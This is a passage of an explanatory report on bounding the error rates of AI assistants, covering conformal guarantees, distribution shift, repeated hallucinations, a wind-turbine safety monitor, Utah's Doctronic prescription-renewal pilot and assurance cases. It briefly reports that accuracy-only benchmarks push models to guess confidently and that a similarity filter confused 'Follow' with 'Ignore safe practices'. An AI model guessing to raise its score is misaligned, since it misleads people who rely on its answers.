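### What an average leaves out

Selective prediction and conformal filtering both normally provide an average guarantee. Suppose 5% of the requests above the threshold belong to a group in which the assistant is wrong 30% of the time, and its error rate on the rest is 0.5%. The average is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 2%

This could be the earlier example of 400 answers with eight errors. About 20 of those answers would come from the difficult group, and they would account for six of the errors. If the group grows to 25% of traffic, the average becomes

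0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 0.5% ≈ 7.9%

although the threshold and the model are the same. Even before that, customers in the group had a 30% chance of a wrong answer from a system with an advertised error rate of 2%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would rather have a 95% guarantee for people of their own age and history.

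No useful method can guarantee this for every individual without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. When inputs vary continuously, the test data almost never contain the same patient twice, so they can't rule out that one patient's outcome will differ greatly from those of similar patients. To keep its guarantee without assumptions, a method must therefore give ranges that are infinitely wide on average, which are useless to the patient.

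Barber and colleagues then asked for less, namely a guarantee for every subgroup above a certain size. There is an easy way to get one. If errors affect at most 0.5% of all patients, then even if they all fall within one group that makes up 10% of patients, that group's error rate is at most 5%. In general,

overall limit = limit for each group × smallest group's share

Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this if it has to protect every possible group of that size. For the insurer, a limit of 0.1% in every group that makes up at least 5% of requests requires an overall limit of 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 tests without an error to establish.

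The theorems concern numerical predictions from continuous data, so they don't apply directly to an assistant that answers questions in words. Some questions also recur word for word, and the insurer could test those individually. But most customers will phrase their question in a new way, and the insurer then has the same difficulty as the doctor.

The insurer can get a guarantee for groups of questions that it lists in advance. It can calibrate a separate threshold for questions about floods, theft and empty houses, with stricter thresholds for groups with more errors. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious setting that applies, so a question about a flood in an empty house would have to pass both thresholds. The list has to stay fairly simple relative to the amount of data, and at a limit of 0.1% each group needs its own 3,000 error-free tests.

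Separate thresholds also protect against some distribution shifts. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so if every group is below the limit, a storm that brings more flood questions can't push the overall rate above it. This protection can fail if the flood questions themselves change, for example if customers start asking about a new government relief scheme.

### When the questions change

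Jung and colleagues tested their guarantee under a mild shift. They split the chatbots in ChatArena into two sets, calibrated on comparisons between chatbots in one set, and tested on comparisons between chatbots in the other.

| Target agreement | Achieved agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
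| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The guarantee held at every level, though coverage fell slightly. But only the source of the answers had changed, and the questions still came from the same collection of conversations. Chen and colleagues found that the conformal guarantee failed under distribution shifts and with distractors intended to mislead the system. They conclude that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

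These results are compatible, because a guarantee may still hold after a change that leaves the link between confidence and accuracy intact. The insurer can't tell in advance which kind of change it will face, so it would have to keep marking a random sample of the answers it shows. In the example above, 400 answers marked after the shift would contain about 32 errors instead of eight, which is easy to notice, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% would add only about one error to a sample that size.

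The table also shows that raising the target from 80% to 90% agreement cut coverage by more than half. Even a 90% target allows one disagreement in ten. These were older models on a subjective task, so an insurer with a current model and clear policy wording should do much better. But its coverage will probably still fall as it tightens the error limit, and may reach zero before the limit reaches 0.1%.

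### Errors the model repeats

A threshold can't remove the highest-scoring errors without rejecting every answer, so coverage can fall to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples that show when agreement between answers helps. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A check for agreement would have caught this. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The right answer is 1, so even the most common answer was wrong.

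Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Five attempts will all produce that answer 77% of the time, and 20 attempts will do so 36% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling, which follows regular patterns, but it can't infer an obscure person's birthday from any pattern. They prove a lower bound on such errors that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. An assistant that receives the policy wording with each question depends less on memorised facts, though it can still misread the wording.

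Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in one study, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a developer who wants a high score will train the model to guess.

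They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each test. A right answer earns one point, abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays on average only if the chance p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing with 30% confidence loses 1.8 points on average. At the insurer's target of 99.9%, a wrong answer would lose 999 points. This scoring rewards a model for abstaining at the right times but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the insurer would still have to calibrate a threshold on its own questions.

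Some developers have made progress with abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. An insurer choosing by accuracy would have picked o4-mini, the worse model for its purpose.

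The researchers reject the claim that errors are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Like the menu of insurance questions considered earlier, it would answer very few of the questions that customers type freely.

### Wind turbine repairs

Both repeated errors and unsafe advice matter in offshore wind maintenance. A wind farm can produce 500 alarms in a day, and technicians have to work out which repairs are needed. *SafeLLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model that reads the alarms and recommends repairs, with two checks on its output.

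The first check generates several recommendations for the same alarms and flags any that differ too much from the others. The paper illustrates this with ten sentences, one of which differs from the rest. It acknowledges that an earlier method based on repeated answers can fail if every answer is wrong, and its own check has the same weakness.

The second check compares each recommendation with a dictionary of unsafe statements and alerts a manager if any statement is too similar. *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models* (Walker, Rothon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,600 unsafe and 400 safe sentences. The best setting caught 86% of the unsafe sentences and passed 77% of the safe ones, for 84% accuracy overall. Rejecting every sentence would have given 80% accuracy, because four-fifths of them were unsafe.

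Text similarity is a poor guide to safety because sentences with opposite meanings can score as similar. "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices", for example, scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. Emde and colleagues' topic filter had the same problem.

The researchers call their results preliminary. They selected the best thresholds on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the figures are probably too high. ChatGPT wrote the sentences and labelled them as safe or unsafe. To bound errors, an operator would need engineers to label a large sample of recommendations for real alarms. The researchers had access to records from one wind farm, but couldn't use them for this test because the repair notes are too vague, with entries like "Work in A4".

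## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In Utah, doctors are checking an AI system's decisions about renewing real patients' existing prescriptions before the state lets it act alone. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot on 6 January as the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The plan is to remove the requirement for a doctor's prior approval in stages, but it was still in place seven months after the announcement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

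The legal basis is a temporary waiver. Licensing officials promise not to act against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreed conditions. The promise is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

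### What the AI may renew

| Condition | Requirement | Kind of boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | on a list of 192 | input feature |
| Request | a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal with no change of treatment | input feature |
| Patient | a Utah resident with a verified identity | input feature |
| Prescription | a photo of the label or bottle that matches the patient and pharmacy records | input feature |
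| Health | acceptable answers to questions on eight subjects | input feature, interpreted by the AI |
| Complexity | below a set threshold | probably a model signal |
| Request for a doctor | none from the patient or pharmacist | human judgement |
| Doctor's approval | needed in the first phase | human judgement |

The drug list limits harm more directly than it limits errors. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Clinicians advising the state also had several riskier drugs removed before launch, based on how much damage a wrong renewal could do rather than how often the AI would make one.

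The list seems inconsistent with the exclusion of drugs that need laboratory tests. It includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, which lower cholesterol, and the same memo describes blood tests as relevant to both. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes pain drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen and naproxen.

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and sends a photo of the prescription label. Doctronic's software reads it, then searches Surescripts, a national source of prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. If it can't read the label, the patient gets only an email address for technical support, which is a poor fallback for someone about to run out of heart medicine. The agreement covers Utah residents, but Axios' *Utah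 permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that patients had to confirm they were in Utah, which a resident on holiday in Nevada couldn't truthfully do.

The AI then asks about:

- the exact drug and dose
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- side effects
- other medicines and supplements
- recent changes in health, including any laboratory tests due
- allergies
- current symptoms

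These answers are input features, but they are much less dependable than the name of a drug, because a patient may not know that their kidneys are failing. The AI also has to interpret the answers. It must pass a case to a doctor if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, contains conflicting information, or exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity. The agreement doesn't specify how the system measures complexity or what the thresholds are. It also doesn't name the underlying language model or require the company to keep the same version.

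Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see which renewals came from the AI. When the Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the request to a video visit.

### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers rated the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

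According to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), company scientists wrote the study and nobody had reviewed it independently. The larger problem is that the study covered urgent-care visits, not renewals. An urgent-care visit usually starts with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still right for them. The state warns in its own memo that the two settings carry different risks and that a patient's history matters most for long-term conditions.

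Even for urgent care, the study's best figure, a match in 99.2% of 500 cases, gives only a loose bound on the rate of mismatches. Four cases did not match, which supports an upper limit of about 1.8%. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

### What the doctors' review could establish

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Press reports at launch gave a different rule for the first phase. Medical Economics (2026), for example, reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The list has nine classes, so if those are the classes meant, the total would be 2,250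 decisions.

By the 3/n rule, reviews without an error would support these limits at 95% confidence:

| Cases reviewed without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| First 250 patients | 1.2% |
| First 250 patients and the next 1,000 | 0.24% |
| 250 decisions in each of nine classes | 0.13% overall, 1.2% in each class |

Under the written agreement, even if the AI makes no errors in the first phase, it could still get 12 in every thousand renewals wrong when it starts to act without prior approval.

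The limit for one group of drugs could be much higher. Five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the first 250 patients would request one of these, and seven correct decisions can't rule out an error rate of 35%. Reviewing 250 decisions in each class would lower that limit to 1.2%, so the rule in the press reports is much better for patients on the riskier drugs.

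The agreement lists the measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. Like an operational design domain, it describes an operating envelope without stating an error limit.

The monthly checks in the third phase would also be slow to find rare mistakes. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and got one badly wrong, a 5% to 10% sample would have only a 5% to 10% chance of including it. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires a review of every renewal. A sample of 100 patients with no errors would not by itself support an error limit below 3%. The state can amend the plan in writing.

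### The first five months

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare reported the main figures, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The AI recommended renewal for 720. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
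- A second doctor looked at those 65 and sided with the AI on about two-thirds, leaving about 22 that neither doctor approved.
- The AI passed the remaining 280 to a doctor, who considered about 87 of these referrals too cautious.

Coverage was therefore 72%. Agreement was 91% after one doctor's review and 97% after a second doctor's. The second review could only raise agreement, because the second doctor checked the first doctor's objections but not the approvals, so any wrongly approved renewals were not rechecked. Doctronic's own doctors did these reviews, though the state has since started an independent one.

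The sample was small. If it had contained 250 recommendations, including eight that neither doctor approved, the upper limit on the rate of such cases would be about 5.7%. Many of these cases may not be errors, since a patient whose doctor wants a blood test may turn out to be fine. The doctors could also have missed errors, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient never mentioned a bleeding ulcer, both the AI and the doctor could approve the renewal and count as agreeing.

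Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Approving all the over-cautious referrals would raise coverage to about 81%. But the company would be moving the boundary after seeing the results, so doctors would need to review a fresh set of cases under the new settings.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Using a published scale of medical risk, Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. This is encouraging, but a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the AI and a doctor working together.

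### Objections and replies

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answers the worry about the first phase but not about the later phases, which are the point of the programme. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

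The American College of Physicians (2026) raised the stronger statistical objection in June, that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence first, including on whether the AI misses important problems. It also warned of automation bias, in which doctors may trust a recommendation because a computer made it. If reviewers noticed only half of the AI's errors, 250 cases in which they found none would support an upper limit of 2.4% on its error rate, instead of 1.2%.

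The state's best defence is a comparison with current practice. In its memo, the state points out that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from pharmacy records alone, and that busy clinics often approve renewals without much review. It also cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and research associating missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. An AI that makes some mistakes could still leave these patients better off. But the state concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. Without an error rate for clinicians, it's hard to judge whether the AI's is acceptable. The state also has no robust evidence of benefit yet.

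Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told Perrone that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The May memo proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and refer patients to a doctor if they report any. Patients on these drugs would also need regular visits and up-to-date laboratory results. The agreement's list also contains ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, but it is not named in the proposal for bleeding questions. Other proposals would restrict steroids and a diuretic, and remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. By July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

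Utah decided not to require access to patients' health records held elsewhere. It recommended that Doctronic ask these patients for the records or offer them a free remote appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both.

Security researchers tested the system and reported potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attack. The state doesn't describe them in its public update, but says that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from issuing controlled substances. However, a review that finds no problems among ordinary patients doesn't establish a limit on what attackers can do. The pharmacy records should offer better protection, because a user can't change them through the chat.

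It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice and capped most damages at $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and, for renewals in the pilot, lifting the cap. Doctronic has AI malpractice insurance, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether such a company has a doctor's responsibility. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medical technology.

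Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs if the pilot goes well. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported in October that Utah had added three pilots of other systems, covering first prescriptions for acne, more renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, these could eventually operate without human review. A renewal starts from a diagnosis and a dose that a clinician has already chosen, but a first prescription for acne does not, so even excellent results from Doctronic's renewals would be little evidence that AI can safely issue first prescriptions.

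## Which kind of envelope an assurance case should claim

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists conditions and reviews, but it doesn't set an error limit or explain why passing the reviews would make the system acceptable. An assurance case has to do both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide such a case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims describe properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence, such as test results, supports them. Each step of the argument justifies a broad claim from narrower ones, up to a single claim at the top.

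The insurer's top claim might be that its assistant is acceptable for answering household policyholders' questions on the website. Four narrower claims would support it:

- At most 0.1% of the answers customers see are wrong.
- The software recognises questions outside the envelope.
- Customers with such questions reach an adviser soon enough.
- The remaining errors do tolerable harm.

The 3,000 clean tests are evidence only for the claim about wrong answers. The other three need evidence of their own.

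A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Its defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For the insurer, a defeater might be "unless the experts marked the answers against last year's policy wording". The insurer then has to show that this didn't happen, repeat the marking, or make a narrower claim. Khlaaf's hazard categories could help the insurer find other defeaters.

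Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters. A record should include the version of the system, the conditions in which the defeater applies, the risk that remains after any fix, and the events that should reopen the question. They also want developers to keep rejected challenges so that a later auditor can see why they were rejected.

### Why the case needs more than tests

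Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 tests without an error, the insurer has about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 answers, or 11 days' worth, will all be right.

If there are good independent reasons to believe that a system has no serious faults, a failure-free test run can support confidence in a period about ten times as long as it could otherwise. For aircraft software, those reasons come from engineers' almost complete understanding of how it works. Nobody understands a language model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check what it does.

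In one of their examples, an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation software can check the drone's position and take over if it strays. The insurer could build a similar guard for figures. If the assistant tells a customer that the house may stand empty for 60 days when the policy limit is 30, ordinary software could compare the figure with the customer's policy record and withhold the answer. This check wouldn't detect that an answer had left out an exclusion, because there would be no figure to compare.

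Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about language models that do one specific job than about general-purpose ones. Developers can work out the hazards from the job, and many such systems need only modest confidence, which statistical testing may provide. The insurer's assistant is probably in this group.

### Where the envelope enters

An assurance case can state an envelope as context, the definitions that limit what its top claim covers. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, are building a case for a simulation of UK airspace used to train and test AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. The context limits this claim to controlled airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, plus some training sectors. They don't yet claim that the simulation meets this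 standard, and are using the case to identify the evidence they still need.

The insurer's assurance case also needs a separate claim that the software can tell which questions fall inside the envelope. This is easier to get right if the insurer separates the conditions for the service from the conditions for the model. A March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, does this by defining an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning component. Developers use the ODD to select training data and to monitor inputs once the system is in use.

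Suppose a customer asks an ordinary question about theft, but her old household policy exists only as a scan, and its table of limits didn't convert into text. She is inside the service's domain, but the model's input is outside the model's domain. The insurer would miss this if it described only its customers and their questions, but would send her to an adviser if it also listed the documents the model can read.

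According to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidance requires applicants to show that they have verified the component across all relevant conditions in its ODD, but there is a fundamental engineering gap in doing so. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes. Werner proposes deriving the component's ODD from a description of how people will use the system, the system's own domain, and a breakdown of its functions. The insurer could follow the same steps, but it could never show that it had covered every way customers phrase a question.

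EASA's rules are still in draft. In November 2025, the agency proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on that proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new version of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation that may operate without a human user present.

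### Three rival claims

The insurer could make any of these claims about its assistant:

- **Category claim:** when a household policyholder's question falls into one of twelve listed categories, such as theft or burst pipes, at most 0.1% of answers are wrong.
- **Threshold claim:** when an answer has a confidence score of at least 0.97, at most 0.1% are wrong.
- **Difficulty claim:** when claims staff rate a question 1 or 2 out of 5 for difficulty, at most 0.1% of answers are wrong.

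Each would also have to name the assistant's release and the period the test questions came from. Recent proposals require similarly specific claims. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, limits every claim to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) ties evidence to a deployment, a test suite and a distribution of tasks, and doesn't allow its use for another deployment. Under that rule, the insurer couldn't rely on good results its supplier had obtained at another insurer.

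| | Category claim | Threshold claim | Difficulty claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence needed | 3,000 clean tests on questions the software accepts | 3,000 clean answers above a threshold fixed in advance | 3,000 clean tests on questions rated easy, and evidence that raters agree |
| Can the insurer check membership before the model answers? | yes, though the software may misjudge the category | no | only if someone rates the question first |
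| Who can audit it? | anyone with the written rule and the logs | someone with the scores and access to the same release | a second panel of claims staff |
| What happens on exit? | an adviser takes the question immediately | the assistant withholds its answer and an adviser takes over | an adviser takes the question after the rating |
| Main defeater | hidden variation within a category | distribution shift | wrong answers to easy questions |

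### Policy type and question category

The best argument for the category claim is that an outsider can check it. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on programs that verify a language model's reasoning, requires an ODD to be a rule about inputs that the developer declares beforehand, "not a post-hoc description of success", so "questions the assistant handles well" wouldn't qualify. An auditor could apply the insurer's rule to last month's questions without knowing which answers were right.

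*Grading the Graders* also recommends testing difficult cases just outside the boundary. If the developer has drawn the boundary honestly, the guarantee should fail on those cases. The insurer could test questions about holiday lets, which its rule excludes. If the assistant answered them as well as questions about ordinary homes, the rule would be excluding customers without reducing errors.

But questions in one category can differ greatly. One customer asks whether she can leave her house empty for three weeks. Another asks about a house that will be empty for 40 days between his lodger moving out and his daughter moving in, except at weekends, when he plans to sleep there. Both questions belong in a category about empty houses. If complicated cases like the second make up 1% of questions, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30. Even if the assistant gets all 30 right, its error rate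 on such cases could be as high as 9.5%.

The software that assigns categories can also be wrong, because it has to infer the category from free text, whereas policy type comes from the customer's account. As with the topic filter, the questions it wrongly accepts could cause most of the errors. The insurer should therefore draw its test sample from the questions the software accepts, including those it accepts wrongly, rather than from questions that experts have sorted correctly.

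Categories are more useful if each has its own guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something like this for cars, with categories they call micro-ODDs. A car might use radar and emergency braking as backup in traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control on a highway. The insurer could check figures in answers about limits, and require every answer about an empty house to include the standard exclusion. The component that selects the guard is the weak point, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it needs assurance too, because a question in the wrong category would get the wrong check.

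### A confidence threshold

The strongest argument for a threshold is that it can separate two questions in the same category. If asked each question five times, the assistant might give the same answer every time to the customer who is going away for three weeks, but three different answers to the one with the lodger. The threshold would then separate the two questions without anyone at the insurer having to think of lodgers in advance.

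But a score of 0.97 has no fixed meaning. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of language models that help run computer networks, says that developers have to calibrate thresholds against a declared mix of tasks, a method of judging answers and a model of the consequences. If a storm raised the error rate, every answer shown would still meet the written condition, and an auditor reading the logs wouldn't notice the increase unless experts had graded some recent answers.

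A threshold also lets through errors that the model repeats, and it doesn't restrict the subject, so under the threshold claim the assistant could give tax advice if its score was high enough.

### Rated difficulty

An envelope defined by difficulty is more likely to work on new kinds of questions. In the study by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, predictions based on what a question demands worked better on unfamiliar benchmarks than predictions based on its wording. Rating questions by difficulty also makes it possible to send the hard ones to the people best able to answer them.

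As with an assessor, though, a good ranking isn't enough. Suppose staff rate 6,000 of the 8,000 monthly questions as easy, and the assistant gets 0.3% of these wrong, compared with 2% of the others. The easy questions still produce 18 wrong answers a month, three times the limit.

Rating a question could also take an adviser as long as answering it. The insurer could have a model predict the staff ratings, but the envelope would then depend on those predictions, and an auditor would have to examine the model as well as the staff.

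The insurer should use the category claim for its publicly declared limit, because only that claim has a boundary outsiders can check without running a model or assembling a panel. That still leaves the variation within each category to deal with.

### A layered claim

A layered claim could cover questions from household policyholders that release 14 of the assistant places in one of the twelve categories and for which it shows an answer. The claim would be that at most 0.1% of those answers are wrong, with 95% confidence, for the mix of questions received from September to November 2026.

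The software first checks the customer's policy and the question's category. The assistant then writes five answers and shows one only if they agree and any figures match the policy record. Otherwise an adviser takes over. Testers use difficulty to choose extra questions to try, and staff use it to choose which answers to review afterwards, but it doesn't affect which answers customers see.

The insurer can test the complete system by running a random sample of accepted questions through it and marking every answer that a customer would have seen. If the assistant shows answers to 80% of accepted questions, the insurer needs about 3,750 questions to get 3,000 answers, and coverage falls from 80% to 64% of all requests.

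An average guarantee can still hide a bad category, so the insurer might add that no category has an error rate above 1%. To be 95% confident about all twelve at once, the insurer can use the Bonferroni correction, which gives

n = ln(0.05 / 12) / ln(0.99) ≈ 546

clean tests per category, or about 6,550 in total. The random sample will supply many of these, and testers can top up the rarer categories.

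It is tempting to use difficulty ratings to save on tests, by taking fewer easy questions and more hard ones. Suppose staff rate 10% of questions as hard, and the insurer tests 1,500 easy and 1,500 hard questions without finding an error. The 1,500 clean tests on easy questions still allow an error rate of about 0.2% there. Since easy questions make up 90% of the total, the limit on the overall rate is

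0.9 × 0.2% = 0.18%

which is worse than the 0.1% that 3,000 random tests would have supported. (This is the least favourable case, with all the errors among the easy questions.) The saving would be real only if the insurer already knew that the assistant rarely fails on easy questions, and the five-task study is a good reason not to assume that.

Testers should therefore run extra tests on questions rated hard in addition to the random sample. Inaccurate ratings then waste some of the testers' time but don't affect the bound. The same applies to reviews of answers that customers have already seen. Staff could choose half of those answers at random and half from the questions rated hardest.

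### When layers multiply safety

Developers often multiply the failure rates of successive checks. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses, the product is one failure in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this naive, because it holds only if the failures are independent, and there is no feasible way to establish that. Several systems may get the same situation wrong because it is hard to interpret.

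Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 2% of accepted questions wrong before any checks. One check tests whether repeated answers agree, and another uses a second model to compare the answer with the policy. Each misses 5% of wrong answers. The share of answers that are wrong and pass both checks depends on how often both miss the same wrong answer.

| How the two checks fail | Wrong answers that both miss | Share of all answers |
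| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Both do badly on the same hard cases | 1.7% | 0.034% |
| Always on the same answers | 5% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, a tenth of the wrong answers are hard to detect. Each check misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest, which still averages 5%. The chance that both miss is

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 1.7%

That is nearly seven times the figure that assumes overall independence, even though the checks are independent within each group. In the bottom row, the second check provides no benefit.

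The insurer could measure the overlap on real errors. In 1,000 wrong answers, both checks would miss about 3, 17 or 50, depending on the row. But with an error rate of 2%, experts would have to mark about 50,000 answers to find 1,000 wrong ones. Testing the complete system 3,000 times takes much less work and requires no assumption about independence.

Checks are more likely to fail together when they rely on the same information. If the search tool fetches the wrong version of a customer's policy, the assistant may give the same wrong answer five times, and the second model will find that the answer matches the document. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same flaw in cars, where a safety monitor that uses the main system's picture of the road can't protect a pedestrian missing from that picture. The insurer's check on figures should therefore take the limits directly from the customer database,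 not from the text the assistant received.

Layers of protection can be worthwhile even when their failure rates can't be multiplied together. A nuclear power station has a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but the second system makes emergency shutdowns rare, and these are disruptive and expensive. For the insurer, better checks on confidence could reduce how often the crude check on figures sends a customer to a busy adviser.

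The mathematics is different when every stage has to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* considers a care robot that must have an acceptable plan, be in conditions it is certified for, and move safely. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

whether or not the failures are independent. In the insurer's case, the software has to choose the right category, the search tool has to fetch the right policy, and the model has to read it correctly. If these succeed 99.9%, 99.95% and 99.9% of the time, then at least 99.75% of answers come through all three without a failure.

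Here, where any one failure spoils an answer, overlap between failures reduces the number of spoiled answers, because several failures can fall on the same one. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 99.9% of answers would be unspoiled. With two checks on the same answer, overlap lets more errors through, because an error gets through only when both checks miss it. An assurance case therefore has to state which arrangement it describes before it combines any probabilities.

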